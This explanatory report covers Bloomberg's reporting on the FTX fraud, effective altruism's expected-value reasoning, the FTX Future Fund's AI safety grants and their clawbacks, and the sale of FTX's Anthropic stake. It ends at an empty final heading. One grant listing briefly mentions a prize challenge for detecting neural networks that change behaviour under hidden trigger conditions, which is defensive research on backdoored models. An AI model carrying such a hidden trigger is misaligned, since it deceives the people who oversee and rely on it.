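# Bloomberg's coverage of the FTX collapse, effective altruism and AI safety funding

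## What did Bloomberg report about Sam Bankman-Fried before and after FTX failed?

Sam Bankman-Fried opened FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in 2019. He already owned Alameda Research, a firm that traded crypto for its own profit. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Customers had asked for their money back, and the exchange was about $8 billion short because much of the money had gone to Alameda. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*.

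Bankman-Fried had said he was getting rich to give the money away. He belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. One of its early recommendations was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. Many effective altruists also came to accept longtermism, the view that protecting the very large number of people who may live in the future is a leading moral priority. That view led some of them to AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Bankman-Fried became a large funder of this work.

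Much of this thinking relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of ten lives, the same as saving ten people for certain.

### The April 2022 profile

Zeke Faux, an investigative reporter at Bloomberg, visited FTX's office in the Bahamas in February 2022 and profiled Bankman-Fried in Bloomberg Businessweek that April. Faux watched Bankman-Fried play a fantasy computer game and handle messages on six screens while addressing the Economic Club of New York by Zoom. He built the profile around the question of whether a person who wants to save the world should first get as much money and power as possible, or whether the pursuit would corrupt him. The magazine Private Wealth reprinted the piece as *A 30-Year-Old Crypto Billionaire Wants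 To Give His Fortune Away*.

The plan went back to a 2012 lunch at which Will MacAskill, then a doctoral student at Oxford and one of EA's founders, explained earning to give to Bankman-Fried, who was studying physics at MIT. MacAskill estimated at the time that a successful banker who gave away half her income could save 10,000 lives over her career. Bankman-Fried took a job at the trading firm Jane Street and gave away about half his salary for three years. In 2017 he noticed that Bitcoin sold for about 10 percent more in Japan than in the United States, and Alameda began by trading on that gap. At the trade's peak, Alameda was sending $15 million back and forth and making $1.5 million every day.

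By the time Faux wrote, the Bloomberg Billionaires Index put Bankman-Fried's fortune above $20 billion. Bankman-Fried said he would keep 1 percent of his earnings, or $100,000 a year if that was more, and give away the rest. He said he had given $50 million in 2021, which is 0.25 percent of $20 billion, and promised at least a few hundred million for 2022, perhaps as much as $1 billion.

Faux did raise doubts. He pointed out that Bankman-Fried had so far given less to charity than he had spent on a Super Bowl advertisement (an estimated $30 million) and the naming rights to the Miami Heat's arena ($135 million over 19 years). He also noted that by 2019 Alameda was earning enough to save a life every hour, by effective altruists' own estimates, but its owners had reinvested the money. Rohan Grey, a law professor who had worked with Democrats on crypto rules, told him that lobbying like Bankman-Fried's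 hindered stronger regulation. Faux also quoted the Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who had written in 2015 that effective altruists take an interest in how power works only to win favor with those who hold it.

Faux questioned whether the money would ever reach charity and how a man with so much of it would affect politics, but not whose money it was. Bankman-Fried supplied FTX's 2021 results ($1.1 billion in revenue and about $350 million in profit), and prosecutors later said that he had inflated the revenue and profit figures he gave to investors. Faux was asking the right sort of question, but probably too late, since prosecutors said the fraud had begun in 2019.

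The Businessweek profile that spring barely mentioned AI. Faux mentioned "rogue artificial intelligence" once, alongside bioweapons and warfare in space, as a danger that sounded like science fiction. Bankman-Fried said his top priority was preparing for pandemics. The profile gave readers little reason to expect that the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaking arm then two months old, would soon matter a good deal to people working on AI risk.

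### The box and the conflict of interest

In the same month, Bankman-Fried appeared on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast with the Bloomberg Opinion columnist Matt Levine. Levine asked him how "yield farming" works, in which traders were earning double-digit or even triple-digit returns by depositing and lending crypto. Nobody could say exactly where the returns came from. Bloomberg published his answer in *Sam Bankman-Fried Described Yield Farming and Left Matt Levine Stunned*.

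Bankman-Fried described a company that builds a box. The box does nothing, though the company probably presents it as something that will replace the big banks. People can put crypto in and take it out again. The company then issues a token, X, and each day gives some of it to whoever has money in the box. He said X should be worth roughly nothing, but in practice the market will value the supply at, say, $20 million. With $100 million in the box, the free tokens amount to a return of 16 percent a year, so sophisticated firms put in more. The box now holds $200 million, which people take as evidence that the box is good. The value of X climbs to $130 million, the return climbs to 60 percent, and another $300 million comes in. "And then it goes to infinity," he said. "And then everyone makes money."

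Levine, who thought of himself as fairly cynical, said this was far more cynical than anything he would have come up with. He summed it up as "I'm in the Ponzi business and it's pretty good." Bankman-Fried conceded that this had a "depressing amount of validity." He then added another step, in which a holder of X could borrow dollars against the tokens and never repay the loan.

A week after the bankruptcy, Levine returned to the Odd Lots podcast for *Matt Levine on the Collapse of FTX and Alameda* (2022) and discussed the balance sheet that Bankman-Fried had just been showing to possible rescuers. Much of it consisted of two tokens: FTT, which FTX had issued, and Serum, which it had helped to start. FTX valued both at prices nobody would have paid for its entire holdings. Levine speculated that Alameda had posted FTT as collateral to borrow FTX customers' money.

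Levine did not claim to have foreseen FTX's collapse. Bankman-Fried's description of the box in April had shocked him, but he took Bankman-Fried to be someone who ran a marketplace and had no opinion on what was traded there. Bankman-Fried also had a commercial motive for mocking "decentralised" products, because they compete with exchanges like his. Levine's account seems fair, since Bankman-Fried was describing other people's schemes and a listener could not have known that the description also fit his own without seeing FTX's private balance sheet.

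Bloomberg's news reporters came closer to the actual problem on 14 September 2022, eight weeks before the collapse, when they published *Crypto Quant Shop With Ties to FTX Powers Bankman-Fried's Empire*, about the conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda. Bankman-Fried owned almost all of Alameda and, by estimate, more than half of FTX. The reporters compared this to the New York Stock Exchange sharing an owner with Citadel Securities, one of the largest firms that trade on it. They also reported that Alameda's known wallets were the largest depositors of stablecoins (tokens that track the dollar) at FTX over seven weeks that summer, and that about half of Alameda's deposits and withdrawals since 2018 had passed through the exchange. Alameda answered that it accounted for only about 2 percent of FTX's trading volume. Both claims could be true, because the reporters measured transfers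 and Alameda was describing trades.

Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, told the reporters that a "Chinese wall" kept customer information from her firm. The story called the worries "largely theoretical" because nobody claimed to have evidence of special treatment.

The September story accurately reported what people knew, but it pointed readers toward the wrong danger. Its sources feared that Alameda had an unfair edge and was making too much money from FTX's other customers. Levine observed in November that Alameda was actually losing money, and FTX was covering the losses out of customers' accounts. The September story might have made readers worry about getting slightly worse prices on FTX, but it gave them little reason to withdraw their savings.

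### What the bankruptcy filings did to the August interviews

The September story drew on long interviews from August. After the bankruptcy filings came out, the reporters went back to their notes. On 18 November, *Sam Bankman-Fried and Alameda CEO Caroline Ellison spoke about red flags* (Massa, Irrera and Miller, 2022) compared the interview answers with the filings.

Bankman-Fried had called Alameda "a wholly separate entity". John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, found no independent governance between the two companies and found that Alameda was exempt from parts of FTX's rules for liquidating accounts. Bankman-Fried had said that FTX had annual audits, but Ray said that nobody should rely on the audited statements. Bankman-Fried had also put the compliance staff at about 100 people, but Ray could not get a complete list of who worked at FTX. When asked where he lived, Bankman-Fried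 had given a long, stammering answer about beanbags, though he had told another Bloomberg interviewer that he shared a large apartment with colleagues.

Ten days later Bloomberg's *FTX Received Some Customer Deposits Via Bank Accounts Held by Alameda* (2022) explained one way that customers' money had reached Alameda. On FTX's instructions, some customers wired their deposits to Alameda's account at Silvergate, a bank that served crypto firms, believing that they were paying FTX. FTX used this route because banks were reluctant to deal with a crypto exchange.

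### Eleven hours with Faux

Faux went back to the Bahamas after FTX collapsed and interviewed Bankman-Fried for 11 hours. Businessweek published the interview in December 2022, shortly before Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried. He admitted to extreme carelessness, saying that he "flew past the bright red flags", but denied theft. Faux spent most of the interview trying to find out whether carelessness alone could explain the missing money.

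They discussed a meeting about Alameda's debts. Lenders had called in their loans during the crypto crash of mid-2022, and Alameda did not have the cash to repay them. As the firm collapsed, Ellison told her staff that the people in charge had known FTX was using customers' money to repay those lenders. Bankman-Fried said Alameda had borrowed too much, but he described no decision to take customers' deposits.

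Bankman-Fried did concede that Alameda had enjoyed looser margin rules than other customers. An exchange that lends on margin holds the borrower's collateral and sells it if its value falls too low, which protects other customers' deposits. A borrower who escapes that rule can lose more than it has put up, leaving other customers to bear the difference. The concession was significant because he had told Bloomberg in August that Alameda used FTX in the same way as anyone else. Prosecutors went further and alleged that he had directed colleagues to alter FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw practically unlimited amounts.

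Then came a spreadsheet, his own reconstruction of where the money had gone.

| Outflow | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying out the rival exchange Binance's stake in FTX | 2.5 |
| Real estate | 0.25 |
| Expenses | 1.5 |
| Venture investments | 4 |
| Acquisitions | 1.5 |
| Mistakes (he used a ruder word) | 1 |
| **Sum of the outflows** | **10.75** |
| **Net total on the spreadsheet** | **−6.5** |

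The outflows exceed the net deficit by $4.25 billion, which is what the two companies had brought in from trading profits and investors who bought shares in FTX. On these numbers, the group spent about two and a half times that amount, and customers' deposits covered the rest. Trading losses, which most people assumed had sunk Alameda, could account for no more than the last billion.

About $5.75 billion of the total went on the property, venture investments and acquisitions, which still existed and included a stake in the AI company Anthropic. This helped Bankman-Fried argue that the money was tied up rather than gone. That was no defence, because FTX had promised customers that it would not use their deposits at all. The spreadsheet may also be unreliable, because he made it after the fact and had an incentive to blame bad bookkeeping. Its deficit is $1.5 billion smaller than the usual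 figure of $8 billion. He told Faux that the $8 billion had been "misaccounted", traced it to customer wires that had gone to Alameda's bank accounts, and said he had been lazy about doing the sums in his head.

Faux's book *Number Go Up* (2023) includes this story in a wider investigation of crypto, much of it about the stablecoin company Tether and the scam compounds in Cambodia where captive workers defraud strangers online. The book opens with Bankman-Fried telling Faux that he is not going to lie. Faux then tells the reader that this was a lie. The book also returns to the February 2022 visit, when Faux sat beside Bankman-Fried and did not see the fraud.

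### Did expected-value reasoning lead to the fraud?

In the December interview, Faux suggested to Bankman-Fried that someone who judges every choice by its expected value might decide that gambling with customers' money was worth it if winning meant billions more for good causes. Bankman-Fried denied that he had thought about it that way.

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total happiness they produce. Cowen asked whether such a person should be neutral about risk to the welfare of the world, and Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then offered a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing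 everything. Bankman-Fried accepted, provided that the second Earth was a real addition and not a place that humans would have settled anyway.

If the present world counts as 1, the bet has an expected value of

0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02

which is 2 percent better than standing still. Cowen's next question was whether he would keep playing. The chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.51 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.1 percent. The expected value meanwhile rises to about 1.22, and every bit of it sits in that sliver of a chance, where there are 1,024 Earths. In the other 99.9 percent of cases there is nothing. Cowen said that this would "St. Petersburg paradox" him into nonexistence, after an old puzzle about a game whose expected payout is infinite though hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Bankman-Fried replied that it might equally lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

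(Professional gamblers have a standard answer to this. The Kelly criterion, a formula for making a bankroll grow over many bets, says to stake 2 percent of it on odds like these. Bankman-Fried was accepting a stake of 100 percent.)

Expected-value arithmetic alone does not justify taking customers' deposits. Suppose someone bets a depositor's dollar at 51 to 49, meaning to give away the winnings. If losing a dollar hurts the depositor just 5 percent more than a donated dollar helps someone else, the expected value is negative (0.51 − 0.49 × 1.05 = −0.0045). But an effective altruist will usually think that a well-donated dollar does many times more good than a dollar in a crypto trader's account. On that assumption the bet looks very good, unless the calculation also includes the ruined customers, the prison term and the disgrace to every cause linked to the money. Someone who believes he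 may not steal would reject the bet whatever its expected value.

MacAskill's reply relied on that last point. He had been an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, and he resigned as FTX collapsed. He wrote in a public statement that EA had for years emphasised honesty, integrity and respect for common-sense moral constraints, and that anyone who had misused customers' money had abandoned its principles entirely. He had argued along these lines before the collapse; Faux's April profile described him saying that altruists should not take jobs that harm society. Still, members of a movement can draw lessons from it that it doesn't teach, and MacAskill acknowledged that he had probably been wrong to treat the misuse of EA ideas as an unlikely danger.

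Bankman-Fried's enthusiasm for expected value may well owe more to his upbringing and to Jane Street than to anything MacAskill told him over lunch. He came across the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer as a teenager. In his questions to Bankman-Fried, Cowen assumed that his mother was a prominent consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their results) and that he was arguing moral puzzles with her at 14. EA gave him a use for the money, and several of his closest colleagues came from the movement.

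The coin flip came up again at the sentencing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* (2024) reported Ellison's testimony that Bankman-Fried would happily flip a coin if tails destroyed the world and heads made it twice as good. With a fair coin, the expected value of that bet equals the value of the world as it is, so in this telling he did not need an edge. Blockworks's *SBF's ambitions went too far, judge says when handing down 25-year sentence* reported that Judge Kaplan described a man who would flip a coin over life on Earth for an imperceptible advantage. Kaplan thought Bankman-Fried had weighed the chance of getting caught against the gains.

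The defence had offered much the same portrait. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reports that Marc Mukasey, Bankman-Fried's lawyer, said his client makes decisions "with math in his head" and without malice, and that the prosecutor Nicolas Roos answered that this meant he would do it again if the maths seemed to justify it. Both lawyers had a reason to portray Bankman-Fried as calculating, Mukasey to show that he meant well and Roos to show that he was dangerous, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

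David Morris makes the fullest case against EA's ideas in *Stealing the Future* (2025). Morris, a financial journalist who worked at the crypto news site CoinDesk when it broke the FTX story, argues that EA gave Bankman-Fried an ends-justify-the-means hubris, which drove the fraud more than greed or negligence did. Beck (2026) reviewed the book for the legal site Lawfare in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* and picked out the sentencing speech as its strongest evidence. Facing decades in prison, Bankman-Fried spent much of his 20 minutes insisting that FTX could have survived. Morris reads this as a sign that he believed his ends had justified his actions.

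Beck was not persuaded that EA was the dominant influence. A taste for gambling, which Morris also describes, would explain much of the same behaviour. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, told herself a similar story about saving the world and had no connection to EA.

The spending fits Morris's theory poorly too. By Faux's figures, FTX committed $210 million to sponsoring a video-gaming team, which brought its marketing to $375 million with the arena and the Super Bowl advertisement, compared with $50 million of donations in 2021. Bankman-Fried maintained that marketing was an investment in later giving. It could have been, but a theory that can explain any expense this way is hard to test. In Faux's December interview, he also came across as someone who had lost track of billions because he could not be bothered to add them up, which is hard to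 square with careful expected-value calculation. The jury rejected his claim of innocent confusion and found that he meant to deceive people, but it did not have to decide why.

On the evidence so far, the reasoning probably made enormous risks feel respectable to him and gave him a flattering account of what the money was for. It is much harder to argue that he would have dealt honestly with his customers without it. His later conduct lends some support to Beck's suspicion that he held the beliefs partly because they were convenient. From prison he has announced that he became a Republican in 2022, and he applied for a presidential pardon in June 2026, the same week that he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

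## How much AI safety work did the FTX Future Fund pay for, and what happened to the grants?

The FTX Future Fund awarded $132 million in total in its first four months, including about $20 million for work on AI. By August 2022 it had probably awarded about $32 million to AI safety. The fund collapsed in November with many promised grants unpaid. Lawyers for the FTX bankruptcy estate, which managed the failed companies' assets under court supervision for the people FTX owed, then asked charities to give money back.

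Little of the information about the Future Fund's grants came from Bloomberg. The fund published its own totals, Fortune and the New York Times reported on its pledges, and charities disclosed their repayments. Bloomberg's Ellen Huet later gave a figure of nearly $600 million for "related causes", which is hard to reach without counting FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic as a gift.

### How the fund chose its grants

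Bankman-Fried supplied most of the FTX Foundation's money, with large contributions from his colleagues Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, ran the Future Fund. His team was Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, later joined by Avital Balwit. At its launch in February 2022, the Future Fund (2022) planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could give away up to $1 billion.

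The Future Fund's open call lasted three weeks. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*. The fund had hoped to attract company founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the promising applications came from people already in the movement or already working on these problems. One reader pointed out that three weeks gave an outsider with a full-time job little time to come up with a plan.

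The fund's regranting programme gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each to award as grants. The idea was that people in a field know of candidates a central office would miss. Staff checked the regrantors' choices for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, and approved most of them. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and got him a grant within 24 hours, so he took up biosecurity policy instead of a job at a law firm.

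When the Future Fund (2022) announced the programme, it declined to publish the regrantors' names. Some readers defended this, arguing that applicants would swamp anyone on a public list or tailor proposals to that person's tastes. One of them conceded that secrecy also made favouritism easier.

The foundation sometimes fell behind on the paperwork for its grants. An administrator at the University of California, Irvine wrote that the university could not confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status. Elizabeth, a freelance researcher who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, recalled in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* that FTX had told her she did not have to pay tax on her grant. She now considers this the clearest warning she had, but at the time she dismissed it as ordinary effective altruist messiness.

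### What the AI money bought

The fund's figures up to mid-June break down as follows. They are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| How the fund chose | All grants | Value ($ millions) | AI grants | AI value ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Open call | 69 | 27 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | 73 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **262** | **132** | **76** | **20** |

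AI accounted for 29 percent of the grants but only 15 percent of the money. Biological risks received $30 million, and effective altruism, including its conferences and student groups, received $34 million. Fortune's AI editor therefore overstated somewhat when he described the fund as focused on AI safety (Kahn 2022, *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*). But some grants in other categories also helped AI safety researchers. Lightcone Infrastructure, for instance, got $2 million partly to run LessWrong, a forum where many of them publish.

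The AI safety recipients included:

- Ought, which got $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. Ought wanted people to supervise the steps a system takes as well as its final answers, which might make it easier to oversee AI on tasks that are hard to check.
- Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, who got $1.5 million for himself, his students and his collaborators to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.
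- The ML Safety Scholars Program, which got up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks.
- AI Impacts, which got up to $250,000 to repeat a 2016 survey that asked AI experts when machines would outperform humans.
- The Trojan Detection Challenge, which got $50,000 for prizes. Contestants had to work out whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under certain hidden conditions.

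Many individuals got much less. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and more than 20 university students each received $3,000 to $20,000 for summer study, mostly in AI safety. The fund probably counted Ought under AI, in which case the other 59 AI regrants averaged about $100,000.

The higher estimates cover a longer period. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* adds up the fund's grants from February to the start of August to get $32 million. The New York Times put the fund's AI safety funding at $30 million, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*.

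At the August pace, the fund would have given AI safety roughly $75 million in a year. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, gave it about $46 million in 2023. The Future Fund estimate is probably too high, since a new funder can begin with a backlog of obvious candidates for grants. But within half a year the fund was giving on a similar scale to Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

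### Promises and payments

These figures count awards, some of which FTX had not yet paid. Kahn reported in November that the fund had pledged $160 million in all, close to the sum of the $132 million it had awarded by June and the $25 million it then expected to award soon. Recipients had already received some of the $160 million. Beckstead and his colleagues did not separate paid grants from unpaid ones in their June report, and the strongest evidence of payments comes from the later disputes over returning the money.

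The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)* (2022). In their letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded the grants. They expected many committed grants to go unpaid.

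Some readers asked whether the team should have had those questions sooner. Kerry Vaughan alleged in the comments that concerns about Bankman-Fried's conduct at Alameda in 2018 had circulated among effective altruism's leaders and reached some of the fund's team, though he did not accuse them of knowing about the fraud. One person who had left Alameda in 2018 disputed parts of Vaughan's account and said there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Another who left that year remembered Bankman-Fried's "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards". Anonymous or half-anonymous comments are weak evidence of what the fund's team had heard, but they suggest that asking former employees about the donor would have turned up concerns.

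The collapse hurt individual grantees most when they had planned their lives around the money. Elizabeth had received $33,000 that summer and spent about 80 percent of it. She could easily stop the project because she was a freelancer with savings and other clients. She knew another grantee who had quit a job and moved to another country expecting FTX's money to keep coming, and then had to pay to move home and start again. Daily Nous warned that philosophy projects on AI and humanity's long-term prospects were also at risk.

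### Why an honest charity may have to repay

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's legal demand for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. It is meant to stop a failing company from favouring some people at the expense of everyone else it owes.

US law makes it easiest to recover payments that an insolvent company made on its debts in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy, a period that for FTX began in mid-August 2022. The estate can usually recover these payments and share them among all the creditors without proving wrongdoing. A grant might fall under this rule if FTX was already legally obliged to pay it, because the payment would then have settled a debt.

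To recover a plain gift, the estate relies on fraudulent transfer law, which covers transfers made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing under federal law and often four under state law. The recipient need not have taken part in any fraud. The estate can show either that the company intended to cheat its creditors or that it was insolvent and did not get reasonably equivalent value for its money. The estate normally has two years after the filing to sue, which gave FTX's lawyers until November 2024.

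Good faith protects a recipient only up to the value of what the recipient gave in return. A landlord who accepted FTX's rent in good faith had provided an office, but a charity that accepted a donation in good faith had provided nothing that FTX's creditors could use. The charity may therefore have to repay a $500,000 donation even if it spent all of it on the research it had promised. Federal law shields some charitable gifts by individuals from these claims, but not gifts by companies.

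A commenter on Elizabeth's post thought this was fair. He argued that a researcher has given up time she could have sold to someone else, whereas a charity that spends a fraudster's $500,000 on cancer research has only done what it exists to do. Repaying the money, in his view, leaves the charity little worse off than if it had never taken it. This seems to overlook that the charity still has to find $500,000, by cutting other work or using money that donors gave for something else. If it would not have started the project without the grant, accepting the grant didn't save it any of its own money.

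### Who paid the money back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had received $1.25 million. It had an easier choice than most grantees because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were willing to make up the difference. ARC concluded in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and it set the money aside. It returned the grant in 2024, less its legal and administrative costs. ARC acknowledged that the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent their grants.

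Effective Ventures was a much larger case, with British and American charities that housed many of the movement's best-known projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, to which the Future Fund had awarded about $14 million. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* in late 2023 that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was $4.3 million, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024), leaving about $22.5 million for the American one.

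Effective Ventures said that all the settlement money came from FTX or from donors who knew about this use and supported it. A law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures still repaid the full amount, perhaps because its lawyers saw little chance of a better deal or because new donors would not give while a claim was unresolved. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly because the FTX affair had exposed the risks of keeping them in one organisation. Most of the settlement money was probably not for AI safety research, though the settlement was larger than the Future Fund's entire AI total in June.

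The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for a 2023 open letter on the risk of extinction from AI, was less cooperative. FTX's new management said in an October 2023 court filing that the center had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022 and had refused to account for it voluntarily, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). The center may well have received the only AI grant the fund's staff had chosen themselves, though the fund's June report did not name the recipient.

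In *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly summarised a court-appointed examiner's 2024 findings for charities that Open Philanthropy's lawyers were trying to help. The FTX companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing anyone, presumably more than a third of it from Effective Ventures. The estate's lawyers began with the largest donations and concluded that the smallest were not worth pursuing, but Molly knew of many people and groups who had received clawback letters over grants of less than $50,000. The Future Fund had made 119 grants of that size by June, worth about $2 million in total.

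After the deadline for lawsuits had passed, Elizabeth decided to return the roughly $6,000 she had left. She emailed the estate for months but got no reply. She planned to give the money to Feeding America, a hunger charity, because she did not want stolen money to fund the causes the thieves had cared about.

### Did other funders fill the gap?

Kahn warned in November 2022 that AI safety research could lose both money and talented students if effective altruism fell into disrepute, but funding continued. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave AI safety about $30 million in 2023, nearly as much as the Future Fund had awarded before August 2022. Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending rose from $46 million in 2023 to $63.6 million in 2024. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts the main funders' combined total for 2024 at $111.2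 million.

Only some of this replaced FTX's money. About $23 million of the 2024 total came from the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI and a fund started by several AI companies, and these funders were probably responding more to the rapid progress of AI than to the loss of FTX's money. Several new funding projects linked to effective altruism planned to give a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million in a year, but *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* leaves open how much of that was additional. Later, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* still described pressing gaps and predicted that new donors would cover them better within a couple of years.

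The field also came to depend heavily on a single foundation again. Open Philanthropy supplied 57 percent of the 2024 total, and *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* still ranks it, under its new name, as by far the largest AI safety funder. Regranting continued on a smaller scale at Manifund, an offshoot of a prediction-market company in which the Future Fund had invested $1 million. The bulletin lists Manifund at $6 million, while the Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for its regrantors to spend in six months.

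## What became of FTX's stake in Anthropic?

FTX's largest payment to anyone working on AI risk was its investment in Anthropic. On 14 November 2022, three days after the bankruptcy filing, Matt Levine went through FTX's last balance sheet, which the Financial Times had reported on that weekend. *FTX's Balance Sheet Was Bad* (Levine, 2022) was mostly about the tokens and the missing customer money, but it also mentioned a $500 million entry for Anthropic.

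Anthropic had publicly named Bankman-Fried as its lead investor that April. Levine added the suggestion that FTX's customers had paid for the investment. *FTX’s Balance Sheet Was Bad* mentions Anthropic in a passage about FTX's support for effective altruism, where it lists the company with charities, pandemic research and Democratic candidates. Levine recalled asking Bankman-Fried at a Bloomberg conference whether his business was to take money from gamblers and pass it to animal charities and Joe Biden. He had assumed at the time that FTX had earned the money honestly in fees, and he now thought the question might not have been cynical enough.

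Anthropic did not really belong in that list, because it had given FTX shares in return for the money. The bankruptcy estate sold those shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. The same shares were worth about $43.3 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026. Bankman-Fried argues that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers, and the rise in these shares is the most striking support for his argument.

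### What Bankman-Fried bought

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and started Anthropic with several colleagues. Mutual acquaintances introduced him to Bankman-Fried soon afterwards, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The two men moved in the same circles and both worried about the risks of powerful AI.

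Anthropic was then a laboratory of about 40 people that had not released a product. Its first funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn and joined by Dustin Moskovitz, had raised $124 million in May 2021. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (roughly "the most regrettable investment in history", 2026), points out that Anthropic's rivals had much richer backers, since Microsoft was funding OpenAI and Google owned DeepMind. Bankman-Fried's $500 million was four times the size of the first round. It made up about 71 percent of what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds, so it probably mattered a great deal to the company's early research.

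The stake gave Bankman-Fried no control over Anthropic. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei said that Bankman-Fried was a good fit because he was optimistic about AI's progress and interested in safety, but that he had shown enough red flags for Anthropic to keep him off the board and give him non-voting shares. Amodei added that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out far worse than he had imagined. By 2025 Amodei had good reason to emphasise his early caution, but the terms of the shares support his account, and a young company doesn't usually refuse a board seat to someone supplying most of its money.

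Within days of FTX's collapse, some effective altruists asked online whether FTX controlled Anthropic and who would inherit that control. FTX's shares carried no voting rights, so nobody would inherit control of Anthropic through them.

News stories give different amounts and dates for the investment, and most of the differences are easy to explain. Bankman-Fried invested $500 million, while $580 million is the size of the whole round, which also included money from Tallinn, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. Some stories date the investment to 2021 and others to 2022 because Alameda made it in October 2021, according to Huxiu, and Anthropic announced the completed round in April 2022.

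The reported size of the stake also varies. Bankman-Fried originally bought 13.56 percent of Anthropic. By early 2024 the stake had fallen to 7.84 percent through dilution, meaning that Anthropic had issued new shares, so the same number of shares made up a smaller percentage of the company. Huxiu, citing the bankruptcy court's documents, puts that number at 44,539,240 shares of Series B preferred stock, the class that Anthropic sold in its second funding round.

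From that number one can work out that Alameda paid about $11.23 a share and that the deal valued Anthropic at about $3.7 billion.

### How the estate sold the shares

In November 2022 there was some doubt that the estate would get even the original $500 million back. The shares had no voting rights and no public market, and Anthropic had the right to set terms for who could buy them.

The estate's advisers tried to sell the stake in the first half of 2023 but stopped that June. The delay benefited the estate because Anthropic released its Claude chatbot to the public in July 2023 and then raised billions of dollars from Amazon and other investors. The bankruptcy court approved a sale in February 2024.

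In March the estate sold about two thirds of the shares for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC, an investment company linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala, which spent $500 million. Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's old employer, spent $100 million, and the Ford Foundation also bought shares. The estate sold the rest about two months later for $452 million.

The two sales add up to $1.336 billion, or $30 for each of the 44.5 million shares. The estate received about 2.7 times what Alameda had paid. The stake had shrunk from 13.56 to 7.84 percent of the company, but the company's value had grown by much more.

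Some later accounts get the sale wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate sold its stake for $884 million, which leaves out the second sale. In November 2026 Grigera Naón wrote that Jane Street had spent the whole $1.34 billion, and gave the likely value of its stake as "over $35 million" in the text and $35 billion in the headline. All of FTX's former shares together would have been worth about $35 billion at the top of the price range Anthropic was then proposing, but Jane Street bought only about 7 percent of them, for $100 million.

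### What the shares would be worth now

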